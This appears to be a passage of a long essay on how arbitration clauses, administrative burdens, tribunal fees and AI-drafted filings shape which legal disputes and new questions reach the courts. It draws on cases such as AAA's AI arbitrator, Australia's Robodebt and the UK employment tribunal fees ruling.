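New subjects still reach the courts. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, found 559 federal opinions up to April 2026 in which artificial intelligence was central to the dispute, and the number had more than doubled since 2023. Intellectual property was the largest category, at 29%, and owners of patents and copyrights often sue companies they have no contract with. Consumer protection accounted for 18%, even though many consumer contracts contain arbitration clauses. Yu and Hutson were not studying arbitration, so they can't show how many consumer disputes it kept out of court. They also found that judges mostly applied existing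 doctrines to the new technology.

The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2022 might offer a better test, because it lets people with such claims go to court despite an earlier arbitration clause. If these clauses had been limiting the supply of precedent, appellate rulings on new questions about harassment should have become more common since then, relative to rulings on race discrimination, which the clauses still cover.

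Several factors complicate the comparison. The Act applies only to disputes and claims that arose after it took effect, so any appeals would come years later. Complaints had already increased with the #MeToo movement in 2017, and Microsoft and Google had stopped requiring arbitration of harassment claims before the Act passed. Some judges have let workers bring other claims, including race discrimination claims, to court in the same case, so the Act has also affected the comparison group. Many early opinions were about the Act's scope. A researcher would have to set those aside, read the rest for new questions about harassment itself, and compare employers that had used arbitration clauses with employers that had not.

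Defenders of arbitration reply that arbitrators follow the courts' precedents, so settled law still protects the parties. Weidemaier's *Judging-Lite* studied the citations in published awards to examine the common belief that arbitrators neither follow nor make precedent. Citations can show that an arbitrator took earlier rulings seriously, but published awards may be better reasoned than most. Even an arbitrator who follows every precedent has none to follow where no court has ruled, as with the forgotten transfer.

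Some fields of arbitration build up their own case law. Arbitrators who interpret union contracts have published awards for decades and often treat earlier ones as persuasive, and New York's maritime arbitrators also publish theirs. In both fields, both sides arbitrate repeatedly and benefit from knowing how a dispute is likely to be decided. A worker or consumer with a single claim has no such interest in precedent, and neither does the arbitrator who would have to write it, because precedent is partly a public good.

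Claimants' lawyers have also made arbitration expensive for companies through mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual claims at once and the company owes a fee on each. After about 75,000 customers filed claims over its Echo speakers, Amazon removed the arbitration clause from its terms in 2021 and let customers sue. Other companies rewrote their clauses so that claims must wait in a queue or proceed in batches. In *Arbitration In Name Only*, Gilles (2026) describes a growing number of challenges to such terms and argues that courts should first ask whether the procedure is really arbitration. These challenges produce precedents mostly about arbitration clauses rather than the underlying pay or privacy claims.

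Many workers can still sue. Government employees and workers without an arbitration clause can go to court, and the Arbitration Act exempts many transport workers. The federal agency that enforces discrimination law can also sue an employer even if the worker agreed to arbitrate. Most major legal questions therefore probably still reach the courts. But the remaining cases disproportionately involve smaller employers, and an underpayment of a few hundred dollars may be worth pursuing only in a group action, which many clauses forbid.

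### Awards drafted by machines

In November 2025 the AAA began offering an AI arbitrator. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool from a major arbitration body to generate awards, and reported that the AAA had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. At first it handled only construction disputes between two parties who agreed to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone.

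Under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the claimant pays $2,500 and the parties submit their arguments and evidence online. An AI system summarises these, and each side can correct the summaries. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the system picks from the AAA's list, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the draft or the system's analysis of the key issues. They therefore can't point out a legal mistake before the award becomes final.

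After the award, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The rules provide no appeal on the merits. Either side can ask a court to enter judgment on the award, and the loser can try to have it set aside on the Arbitration Act's narrow grounds. The award is binding unless the parties agree at the start that it will be advisory.

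The system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm expected the tool to cover other kinds of cases later that year. The AAA advertises savings of 35 to 45% in cost and 20 to 25% in time, but without completed awards, those figures seem to come from tests rather than real disputes. The AAA also offers a simulator based on the same technology, which lets one side see a likely outcome before filing. If the tool becomes popular, a party could roughly predict the draft award before deciding whether to agree to the process.

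Past awards would then influence future ones, and outsiders couldn't examine how. A construction company could not read the 1,500 awards to learn how the system would probably interpret a clause, and no judge would have approved that interpretation. The AAA's human arbitrators could correct a doubtful reading in individual cases, but nothing would require them to correct it the same way each time.

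In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award that had dismissed a clinic's claim for CAD 1,225,000 as too late. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal authority in the award. The arbitrator said he had written the decision himself and then used an AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. The judge concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision and ordered the parties to appoint another arbitrator.

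The same judge rejected the argument that the award was contrary to public policy, because a legal error is not a ground for annulment in Quebec either. A court could therefore annul the award over invented authorities, but not over a wrong interpretation of real ones. An American court might also be more reluctant to find improper delegation in an AAA case, since the parties agree in advance to let the system prepare a preliminary decision.

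Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, propose arbitration conducted entirely by machine. Their system, Arbitrus.ai, takes in the parties' arguments and writes the decision. They tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no invented sources, no incomplete answers and two sources that didn't support the point they were cited for. They conclude that it performs as well as human arbitrators and would cut the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000.

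Gandall is the chief executive of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind the system, and McLaren is its chief technology officer. The company has applied for a patent, so both stand to gain if businesses adopt the system. Checking sources in made-up cases also shows little about how the system would handle conflicting evidence from real parties, or questions that no source addresses.

Some expect private automated arbitration, helped by the Federal Arbitration Act, to take over much of what public courts do now. The Act therefore matters to any plan to keep human judges in charge of the law. Even if a legislature required human judges to hear every appeal from a machine's decision in the public courts, companies could still send the same disputes to private machines. Unless Congress also changed the Act, a human judge reviewing a private machine's award would usually have no power to correct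 its reading of the law.

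## Why few people challenge mass government decisions

When a government agency refuses someone a benefit, that person usually keeps the right to appeal, unlike a worker bound by an arbitration clause. The appeal is often free, yet many people accept refusals that they might have overturned. Agencies make millions of these decisions under fixed rules, so people's responses to them give some idea of how people would respond to cheap first rulings by machines.

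Much of the reason few people appeal is administrative burden, which is the time, knowledge, money and stress involved in claiming a benefit or challenging a decision. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out that an appeal is possible, what the refusal letter means and which evidence might change the result. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, collecting medical records and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of having no control. Brown (2022), in *Ask an Expert*, gives the example of a process that makes people relive traumatic events.

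In an *American Prospect* interview, Moynihan told Thomhave that "red tape" usually refers to the rules themselves, while "administrative burden" refers to how people experience them. The same two-page form can be easy for an accountant and nearly impossible for someone with severe depression.

Herd and Moynihan later argued in a book that many burdens are deliberate policy choices and often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. A burden might still be defensible if it mainly discouraged people with weak claims. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li tested whether burdens work this way, using closures of local Social Security offices in the United States. After a closure, the number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by 16%. The closures therefore kept out many people who would have qualified,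 and the effect was largest among those with moderately severe conditions and little education.

### A disability claim from refusal to federal court

A warehouse worker with a damaged back might apply for Social Security Disability Insurance, the US programme for people who have paid into the system and can no longer work. A state agency reads her medical records and denies her claim because it thinks she could do a desk job. She has four levels of appeal, with 60 days to start each one, according to AllLaw's *The Social Security Disability Appeals Process*. She can first ask for reconsideration, in which a different examiner reviews the claim. The next level is a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official of the Social Security Administration who can question her directly. She can then ask the Administration's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision, and after that she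 can sue in federal court.

The whole process can take years, so the hearings held in any one year mostly concern claims that the agency first refused much earlier. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) warns that only records that follow the same claims through every stage give a complete picture. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* does this for applicants grouped by the year they applied. Workers who applied in 2020 are the latest group whose claims were nearly all finished:

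| Stage | Medical decisions | Share of earlier refusals that got this far | Claims allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 1,175,098 | – | 394,543 | 34% |
| Reconsideration | 406,808 | 52% | 51,747 | 13% |
| Hearing or above | 269,303 | 76% | 142,982 | 53% |

The shares are approximate because ten states had been testing a system without reconsideration, and a few early applicants in 2020 may have skipped that step. The table also omits about 706,000 applicants whom the agency rejected on technical grounds, most often because they had too few recent work credits.

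Almost half of the 780,555 workers initially refused on medical grounds, roughly 374,000 people, did not ask for reconsideration. Only one in eight of those who asked succeeded at that stage, but 53% of those who continued to a hearing won. In the end, about a quarter of all the workers initially refused won their claims. The success rate at hearings is not direct evidence about the people who never asked for reconsideration.

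Reconsideration adds an average of eight months to an appeal, according to a fact sheet by claimants' representatives that the Empire Justice Center cites. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make reconsideration optional. That would remove one point where people give up, but it would also send more weak claims to hearings.

People with little income or savings can claim Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a related benefit with the same appeal stages. Of the adults who applied in 2020 and lost at reconsideration, 72.9% appealed again, according to the Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2025 SSI Annual Report*. They won 37.9% of the cases decided so far. Appeals dismissed because the claimant filed late or missed the hearing count as losses, so some losses reflect the burden of appealing rather than the strength of the claim.

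The published tables combine hearings with the Appeals Council, which turns down most requests for review. *A Study of Social Security Disability Litigation in the Federal Courts* (2016), by Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus, covers the last stage, the federal trial courts. Claimants were filing about 18,000 lawsuits a year, and judges sent roughly 45% of the cases back to the agency. For the warehouse worker, winning that order would usually mean another hearing rather than a benefit. The case could set a precedent only if one side took it to a federal appeals court, where Social Security makes up a much smaller share of the cases than in the trial courts.

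These claimants appeal much more often than civil litigants do. A successful claim can be worth years of monthly payments, and lawyers will take a case for a capped share of the overdue benefits. Most of the disputes are about facts, such as how much the claimant can lift or how long they can sit. A few raise questions of law that affect many claims, such as how much weight an adjudicator must give the opinion of the claimant's own doctor.

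### What successful appeals reveal about the rest

Far fewer people appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the federal health coverage that mainly serves people over 65. For many services, a doctor must first get the insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation. The newest figures, from the health research organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), show that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed their decisions in 80.7% of the appeals.

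The same appeal statistics could mean that about 9% of all refusals were wrong, or 81%, depending on which refusals people appeal. On these rates, out of 1,000 refusals, people appeal 115 and win 93. If doctors can recognise a wrongful refusal and always appeal it, the other 885 refusals are all correct and the error rate is about 9%. If the paperwork deters everyone equally, however strong their case, another 714 refusals are wrong and the error rate is 81%.

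The only way to tell them apart is to check refusals that nobody appealed. In 2022, the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a review of 250 prior-authorisation refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The review found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures for 2019 show that people appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about 6% of all refusals were reversed.

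Combining the two gives a rough estimate of the error rate among unappealed refusals. If 130 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong and appeals corrected 60 of them, about 70 errors remained among the 925 refusals that nobody appealed, or 8%. The share could be as high as 14% if the successful appeals mostly involved refusals that the reviewers would have considered correct. This is possible because, as KFF points out, insurers often reverse a refusal after the doctor sends a missing document. The sample was small and the insurers were not exactly the same, but the rate was evidently far below 80%.

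Even if only 8% of the 3.6 million refusals that went unchallenged in 2024 were wrongful, that would be nearly 300,000, compared with about 380,000 that insurers reversed on appeal. There also seem to be more strong cases that people have not appealed. The share of refusals appealed rose by half between 2019 and 2024, but the success rate stayed above 80% throughout. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the success rate should have fallen.

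A high success rate can also reflect how the organisation being challenged makes its first decisions. Among the large insurers, the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. An insurer that refuses first and reads the full file only on appeal will reverse itself more often than one that examines each request carefully at the start, even if the careful insurer makes just as many mistakes that nobody notices.

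Nearly all of these disputes are about the facts of a patient's condition, such as whether she needs 14 therapy sessions or 10. Some could raise a legal question. Since the 2024 plan year, a federal rule has barred the insurers from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does, and people could disagree about what counts as stricter. But if the insurer approves the treatment on appeal, the patient has no reason to go to court, and nobody outside the company learns how it interpreted the rule.

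### A compulsory second look in Britain

In Britain, people with a long-term illness or disability can claim Personal Independence Payment (PIP). A case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions decides the claim, usually after an assessment of how the person copes with everyday tasks. A claimant who disagrees must ask the department to look at the decision again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, before she can appeal to an independent tribunal.

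In the quarter to April 2026, DWP changed the award in 26% of reconsiderations and took an average of 43 days to decide them, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*, a summary on an advice website. These reconsiderations are quicker and succeed more often than those in the American disability system, but many claimants still stop at this point. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* show that 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal.

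The department conceded 19% of those appeals before the tribunal heard them, and 45% of those that concerned a review of an existing award. These concessions resemble settlements. The claimant gets a better award without a hearing, but if her case depended on an unclear rule, the tribunal never interprets that rule.

The same system can look very unreliable or almost perfect, depending on the denominator. Claimants won 64% of PIP appeals in the quarter that Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* covers, but DWP reports that tribunals overturned only 3% of initial decisions at a hearing. Neither number is the department's error rate. The 3% is a share of all initial decisions, including awards that claimants were happy with and refusals they never challenged, and it leaves out decisions that the department changed itself.

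A system in which most disputes are about facts can still produce important law. PIP claimants score points for difficulty in planning and following a journey, and for several years it was unclear whether severe psychological distress could count towards the higher scores. In *MH*, a 2016 case, the Upper Tribunal, whose rulings bind the tribunal below it, held that it could count. The government changed the regulations to reverse the result, and the High Court struck down that change in December 2017. The department then announced a review of about 1.6 million claims. Most people who benefited from the ruling had never appealed, but at least one claimant had to go through reconsideration and a first hearing before the Upper Tribunal could settle the point.

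### Clearer notices and legal help

Several experiments have tested whether reducing the burden of challenging a decision affects how many people do it. *My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (2020), by Brad Nathan, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Alejandro Zentner, studied homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, who can protest against the official valuation used to calculate their property tax. It used a natural experiment and a randomised one, and found that homeowners responded strongly to both the potential savings and the trouble of protesting. A county could therefore change the number of protests considerably by making them easier or harder, without changing the accuracy of its valuations.

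Better notices can also reduce the number of people who ignore a lawsuit. *The Problem of Default, Part I* (2015), by James Greiner and Andrea Matthews, describes a randomised study of people whom creditors had sued in Boston. Those who received plain-language letters explaining what was happening and encouraging them to respond were more likely to take part in their cases. A similar letter might persuade the woman with the store card to answer the complaint, though she would still have to recognise that the forgotten transfer mattered.

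People are more likely to use an option when they are offered help with it than when they are only told about it. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment with older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food benefits but did not receive them. Over the following months, 6% of those who received no special contact enrolled, compared with 11% of those who were sent information and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. These were new applications, not appeals, but someone challenging a refusal also has to understand a letter, complete a form and find supporting documents.

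The evidence on lawyers is less clear. Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, randomly offered help from a Harvard student legal clinic to people with appeals over unemployment benefits. More than 70% of claimants won both in the group offered help and in the group that wasn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some people who weren't offered help found a lawyer elsewhere. The offer made cases take longer. Everyone in the experiment had already contacted the clinic about an appeal, so it couldn't measure how many more people would appeal if they knew help was available.

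Legal help can even reduce the number of appeals. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (Hilary Hoynes, Nicole Maestas and Alexander Strand, 2022) uses differences in the local presence of disability law firms to estimate the effect of having a representative from the start of an American disability claim. Representation led to earlier awards for people who would otherwise have won only on appeal, discouraged appeals that had little chance of success, and shortened the total process by nearly a year. A falling appeal rate can therefore reflect better first decisions rather than people giving up.

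Most of the disputes in these studies were about facts, such as the value of a house, the reason a worker lost a job or the contents of a medical record. Clearer notices should help in these cases because the person affected often knows the facts better than the agency. They are much less likely to notice that the agency has misunderstood the law, especially if it treats everyone else the same way.

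### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied an unlawful calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. From 2016, the government used an automated system to compare welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each two-week period, but if a person didn't supply old payslips or bank records, the system could spread the annual figure evenly and treat the average as actual earnings.

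A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while receiving benefits in the second half. The system would spread the A$13,000 evenly across the year's 26 two-week periods, treat the resulting A$500 as unreported income in each period she was on benefits, and issue a demand for repayment. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

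Her case raised a factual question about when she earned the money and a legal question about whether an average could prove a debt. If she found her payslips, the department could correct the figures without answering the legal question. If she couldn't find them, she might assume the debt was real and pay it. Either way, no judge would consider whether the method was lawful.

Some recipients did take their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat as a tribunal member, decided that averaging alone did not establish a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four other cases that year, and the government appealed none of them. The recipients had won, so they had no reason to appeal either. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, and they did not bind the department in other cases. By not appealing, the government lost only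 those individual debts and could keep using the method on everyone else. An appeal would have taken the issue to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, and possibly on to the Federal Court.

This is the repeat player's strategy that Galanter described, with an unusually large number of one-shotters on the other side. The strategy also worked in court for a while. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and the department recalculated the debt as zero before the judge could rule on the method. The same legal service then brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. On 27 November 2019, more than three years after the automated scheme began, the government conceded, and the court declared with the government's agreement that the demand was invalid.

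When the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The government therefore did not need the tribunal's rulings to discover the problem, but other people could not learn of it from those rulings because they were unpublished. The commission recommended publishing first-level social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, so that a person could find out that someone else had successfully challenged a similar debt.

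## What happens when challenging a decision becomes dearer or cheaper

The cost or effort of challenging a decision sometimes changes suddenly, which lets researchers compare what people did before and after. In 2013 the British government began charging workers to bring employment claims. This sharply reduced both claims and appeals, and the UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017. Since late 2022, chatbots have made it much easier to draft a lawsuit or an appeal without a lawyer. They have probably increased the number of American lawsuits, but there is much less evidence about their effect on appeals.

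### The British employment tribunal fees

Employment tribunals in Great Britain decide most disputes about unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination at work. Until July 2013, workers paid nothing to bring a claim or to appeal on a point of law to the Employment Appeal Tribunal. The government then began charging a single claimant £390 for a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as unfair dismissal. An appeal cost £1,600. Poorer claimants could pay less, but generally not if they and their partner had £3,000 or more in savings.

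According to the Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), reproduced by Employment Cases Update, the government's higher forecast was that claims would fall by 5% for every £100 of fee, or by about 20% for simple claims and 60% for complex ones. Claims actually fell by 66 to 70% in the long run, and simple claims fell more than complex ones. The government's review estimated that a stronger economy would have reduced claims by individuals by only about 8%.

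The yearly totals below come from MFMac's *Employment Tribunal Awards statistics 2014* (2015) and, for the last two rows, Pinsent Masons' *Slight increase in employment tribunal claims after fee repeal*:

| Year to March | Claims | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 191,541 | None |
| 2014 | 105,803 | From 29 July 2013 |
| 2015 | 61,308 | All year |
| 2017 | 88,476 | All year |
| 2018 | 109,685 | Until July 2017 |

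Claimants won less often after the fees were introduced, although they should have won more often if the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims. In the year to March 2013, claimants won at a hearing in 11% of cases and lost in 7%, according to the Law Gazette. Most of the others settled or withdrew. In the last three months of 2015, claimants won in 6% of cases and lost in 6%. The government accepted in court that it had no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

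A flat fee discourages small claims more than weak ones. Suppose a worker is owed £400, has a 90% chance of winning, and must pay £390 to bring her claim. Tribunals normally ordered a losing employer to refund the fee, but only about half of successful claimants received their full award. If a win gives her an even chance of collecting the £790 for the award and fee, her claim is worth about £356, which is less than the fee. On the same assumption, a dismissed manager with only a 15% chance of winning £20,000 can expect about £1,590, so it makes sense for him to pay a £1,200 fee.

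The awards fit this explanation. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000. By 2015/16, 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. The fees didn't encourage settlement, and some employers reportedly put off negotiating until they saw whether the worker would pay the fee.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal hears only points of law, so its caseload is a better guide than most to the supply of legal questions, though many of those questions are not new. Appeals fell by 55% after the fees began, according to a report by the senior judge responsible for tribunals, which the law firm Kingsley Napley summarises. Some workers may have been unwilling to pay £1,600 to appeal, but there were also far fewer first rulings to appeal against. Claims had fallen even further, so there were roughly 40% more appeals per claim. The appeal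 rate could therefore have risen even though the appellate judges received less than half as many cases. The comparison is rough, since appeals come months after claims and one dispute can produce hundreds of claims.

In the year the fees ended, claims rose by 24%, though they stayed well below their 2013 level, and appeals rose by 12%, to 996. But the fees had still applied for the first four months of the year, and many of the new claimants would not yet have had a ruling to appeal.

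### Why the Supreme Court struck the fees down

The trade union UNISON began its challenge to the tribunal fees in June 2013. It lost twice in the High Court and once in the Court of Appeal before seven Supreme Court justices ruled unanimously in its favour in July 2017. A worker deterred by a £390 fee would have had little reason to pay for a four-year case about whether the fee was lawful. UNISON had more reason to do so because it was a repeat player with many members who might need a tribunal.

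The government argued that the fees had discouraged people from claiming, but that nobody had proved the fees had prevented anyone from doing so. The Court of Appeal largely agreed, because everyone who stayed away might have been able to pay but chosen not to. The Supreme Court held that families must be able to afford the fees in practice without giving up ordinary and reasonable spending. It added that even an affordable fee could be unlawful if no sensible person would pay it to pursue a small claim. Claims had fallen so far and for so long that the justices inferred many people could not afford the fees.

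The government had also assumed that tribunal claims benefit only the people who bring them and those who provide the service. Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, called this "demonstrably untenable". He cited Donoghue v Stevenson, the 1932 case which established that manufacturers owe a duty of care to consumers. In a 2013 case, Dumfries and Galloway Council v North, classroom assistants and nursery nurses sought to compare their pay with that of male manual workers such as refuse collectors. The ruling settled an uncertainty in equal pay law, which a private settlement would have left unresolved for other workers and employers. Lord Reed also noted that the government's written argument relied on more than 60 earlier cases, each brought by someone else.

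He also argued that routine claims help more people than the claimant, because an employer has more reason to pay wages on time, or to settle fairly, if it knows that a worker can go to a tribunal. Most workers benefit without ever making a claim. Ford, in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*, likewise criticises the government for ignoring the public function of individual claims.

The first argument resembles Landes and Posner's view of precedent as a public good. But, as with arbitration, nobody knows how many cases courts need to develop the law, and in Donoghue v Stevenson a single consumer's claim was enough to establish that manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care.

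### AI and people without lawyers

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Between 2005 and 2022, about 23,200 cases a year, or 11% of the total, involved someone without a lawyer. The number rose to 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, when the share reached 16.8%. Another 29,323 had followed by May 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

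The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so there is little sign that people were mainly replacing lawyers with chatbots. Nearly all of the growth came from plaintiffs. It was strongest in types of cases where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and there was almost none in fields such as patents. A federal lawsuit still costs $405 to file, but a chatbot can draft the complaint for almost nothing and may alert someone to a claim she didn't know she had.

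Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through a commercial AI detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to prove that AI caused the rise in lawsuits.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has grown, and federal agencies have cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may leave more people to sue for themselves. The share of cases without lawyers also rose after the 2008 financial crisis, long before chatbots. But the number of federal defendants without lawyers has fallen slightly, which would be unexpected if debt suits were the main cause. The sharp rise in 2024 also came before the enforcement cuts of 2025.

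AI detectors provide weaker evidence. Stanford researchers found that one detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. After recalibrating the detectors using court filings with citations that AI had evidently invented, they still found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. That figure excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. AI has therefore probably contributed to the rise in federal lawsuits, but nobody knows how much.

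Cheaper drafting with chatbots has not clearly made the average case weaker. Among federal cases brought without lawyers that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed 60% before chatbots and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in the complaints, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that chatbots favour. Courts dismissed 61% of the finished cases with strong signs of AI and 54% of the others, but plaintiffs' win rates did not differ significantly. If more people sue and the win rate stays the same, the number who win will rise.

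The researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide involving AI-generated errors by April 2026, about 800 of them in American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. A Missouri litigant without a lawyer also had to pay $10,000 for invented citations, according to NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*.

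### AI or debt collection in state courts

State courts handle far more cases than federal courts, and debt collection is a rival explanation for the recent growth in their caseloads. In the states with early 2025 figures, contract cases rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million, according to the NCSC. Small claims rose from 671,000 to nearly a million. A smaller group of states separately reported cases brought by sellers and lenders, which rose from 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000.

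If chatbots were mainly helping individuals to sue, injury claims should probably have grown quickly too, but they rose only modestly. This isn't conclusive, because injured people can often find a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings. The timing also points to debt collection as the main cause. Contract disputes were already driving growth in 2022, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year.

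However, Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies already use AI in debt collection, so the growth in debt cases doesn't rule out AI as a cause. An NCSC researcher told Law360 that court administrators don't know whether AI is increasing the number of cases. A better test would check whether lawsuits by creditors that adopted AI grew faster than lawsuits by similar creditors that did not.

If AI mainly makes it cheaper for the finance company to sue, more cases like the one against the woman with the store card will end in default judgments. A chatbot could help her respond to the lawsuit, but only if she thought to use one.

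### Appeals and refused benefits

Appeals have not yet risen as much as lawsuits. Federal cases involving people without lawyers rose by 32% in the year to September 2025, but their filings in the regional courts of appeals rose by only 9%. The appellate figure includes prisoners. Courts had not yet ruled on many of the new lawsuits, so a larger increase in appeals may follow.

There is also no clear sign that AI has led more people to sue over refused benefits. In Social Security cases, Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared. Shah and Levy found that the share barely changed in their group of complex cases, which includes lawsuits over disability benefits and employer benefit plans. Yet their conclusion lists benefits appeals among the areas with the largest increases, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

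Social Security claimants can often find a lawyer, so they may need a chatbot less. AI could matter more in appeals within an agency or insurance company, where a person may only need to write a letter and attach medical records. Federal court records don't cover those appeals.

### More new questions, but harder to find

By making complaints cheaper to draft, AI could bring new questions to court from people who would otherwise have stayed away. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of complaints with strong signs of AI use came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints. A Google engineering manager named Zhong and his son used AI to draft lawsuits over the treatment of Asian American applicants and had some early success, according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

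But the judges might find fewer new questions even if more arrive. Suppose that 1,000 appeals a year contain 10 new questions, and that court staff can read 500 appeals closely. If they choose appeals at random, they will find five of the questions on average. If cheaper drafting doubles the number of appeals and raises the new questions to 15, the staff will read only a quarter of the appeals and find fewer than four of the questions on average.

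In practice, staff don't choose at random, but AI can make the usual signs of a serious argument less reliable. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) describes filings at a defence law firm that looked increasingly professional but remained legally unsound. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, complaints with strong signs of AI contained more legal citations than the others, but courts dismissed them more often. An argument can also seem new only because the reader doesn't know the field. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage companies say that many recent lawsuits repeat arguments that have already been debunked.

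An invented precedent can instead make an open question look settled. If a chatbot gives the woman with the store card a fictitious ruling that forgotten transfers don't count, the judge may discover the citation is false and reject her argument without noticing that no real precedent exists either way.

AI can also make a new point easier to see. Some judges find AI-assisted cases easier to decide, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Without help, the woman might write three pages about her finances and never mention the transfer. A chatbot that prompted her for the date of each payment could put the legal question in the first paragraph.

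### How courts have responded

Appellate courts have begun to push back against long or baseless AI-generated filings. In September 2026, a Florida appellate panel criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In October, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such material (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). In November, another Florida appellate court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing documents for himself in his case after he allegedly flooded the trial court with AI filings (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

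A ban on one person who has repeatedly abused the system is unlikely to keep many new legal questions out of court. Heavy fines for mistakes could have a wider effect, because they may deter people who have a good argument but no way to check a chatbot's citations. The rules also vary from place to place. North Carolina's Supreme Court has left rules on AI to local courts, and only one trial court district there has adopted an order on AI, according to Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*.

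Courts are also using AI to manage their caseloads. A Texas project uses it to sort cases into categories, according to Michigan News Source. Like Brazil's VICTOR system, such a tool might miss an unfamiliar dispute, though staff could check for this by reading a random sample of the cases it marks as routine.

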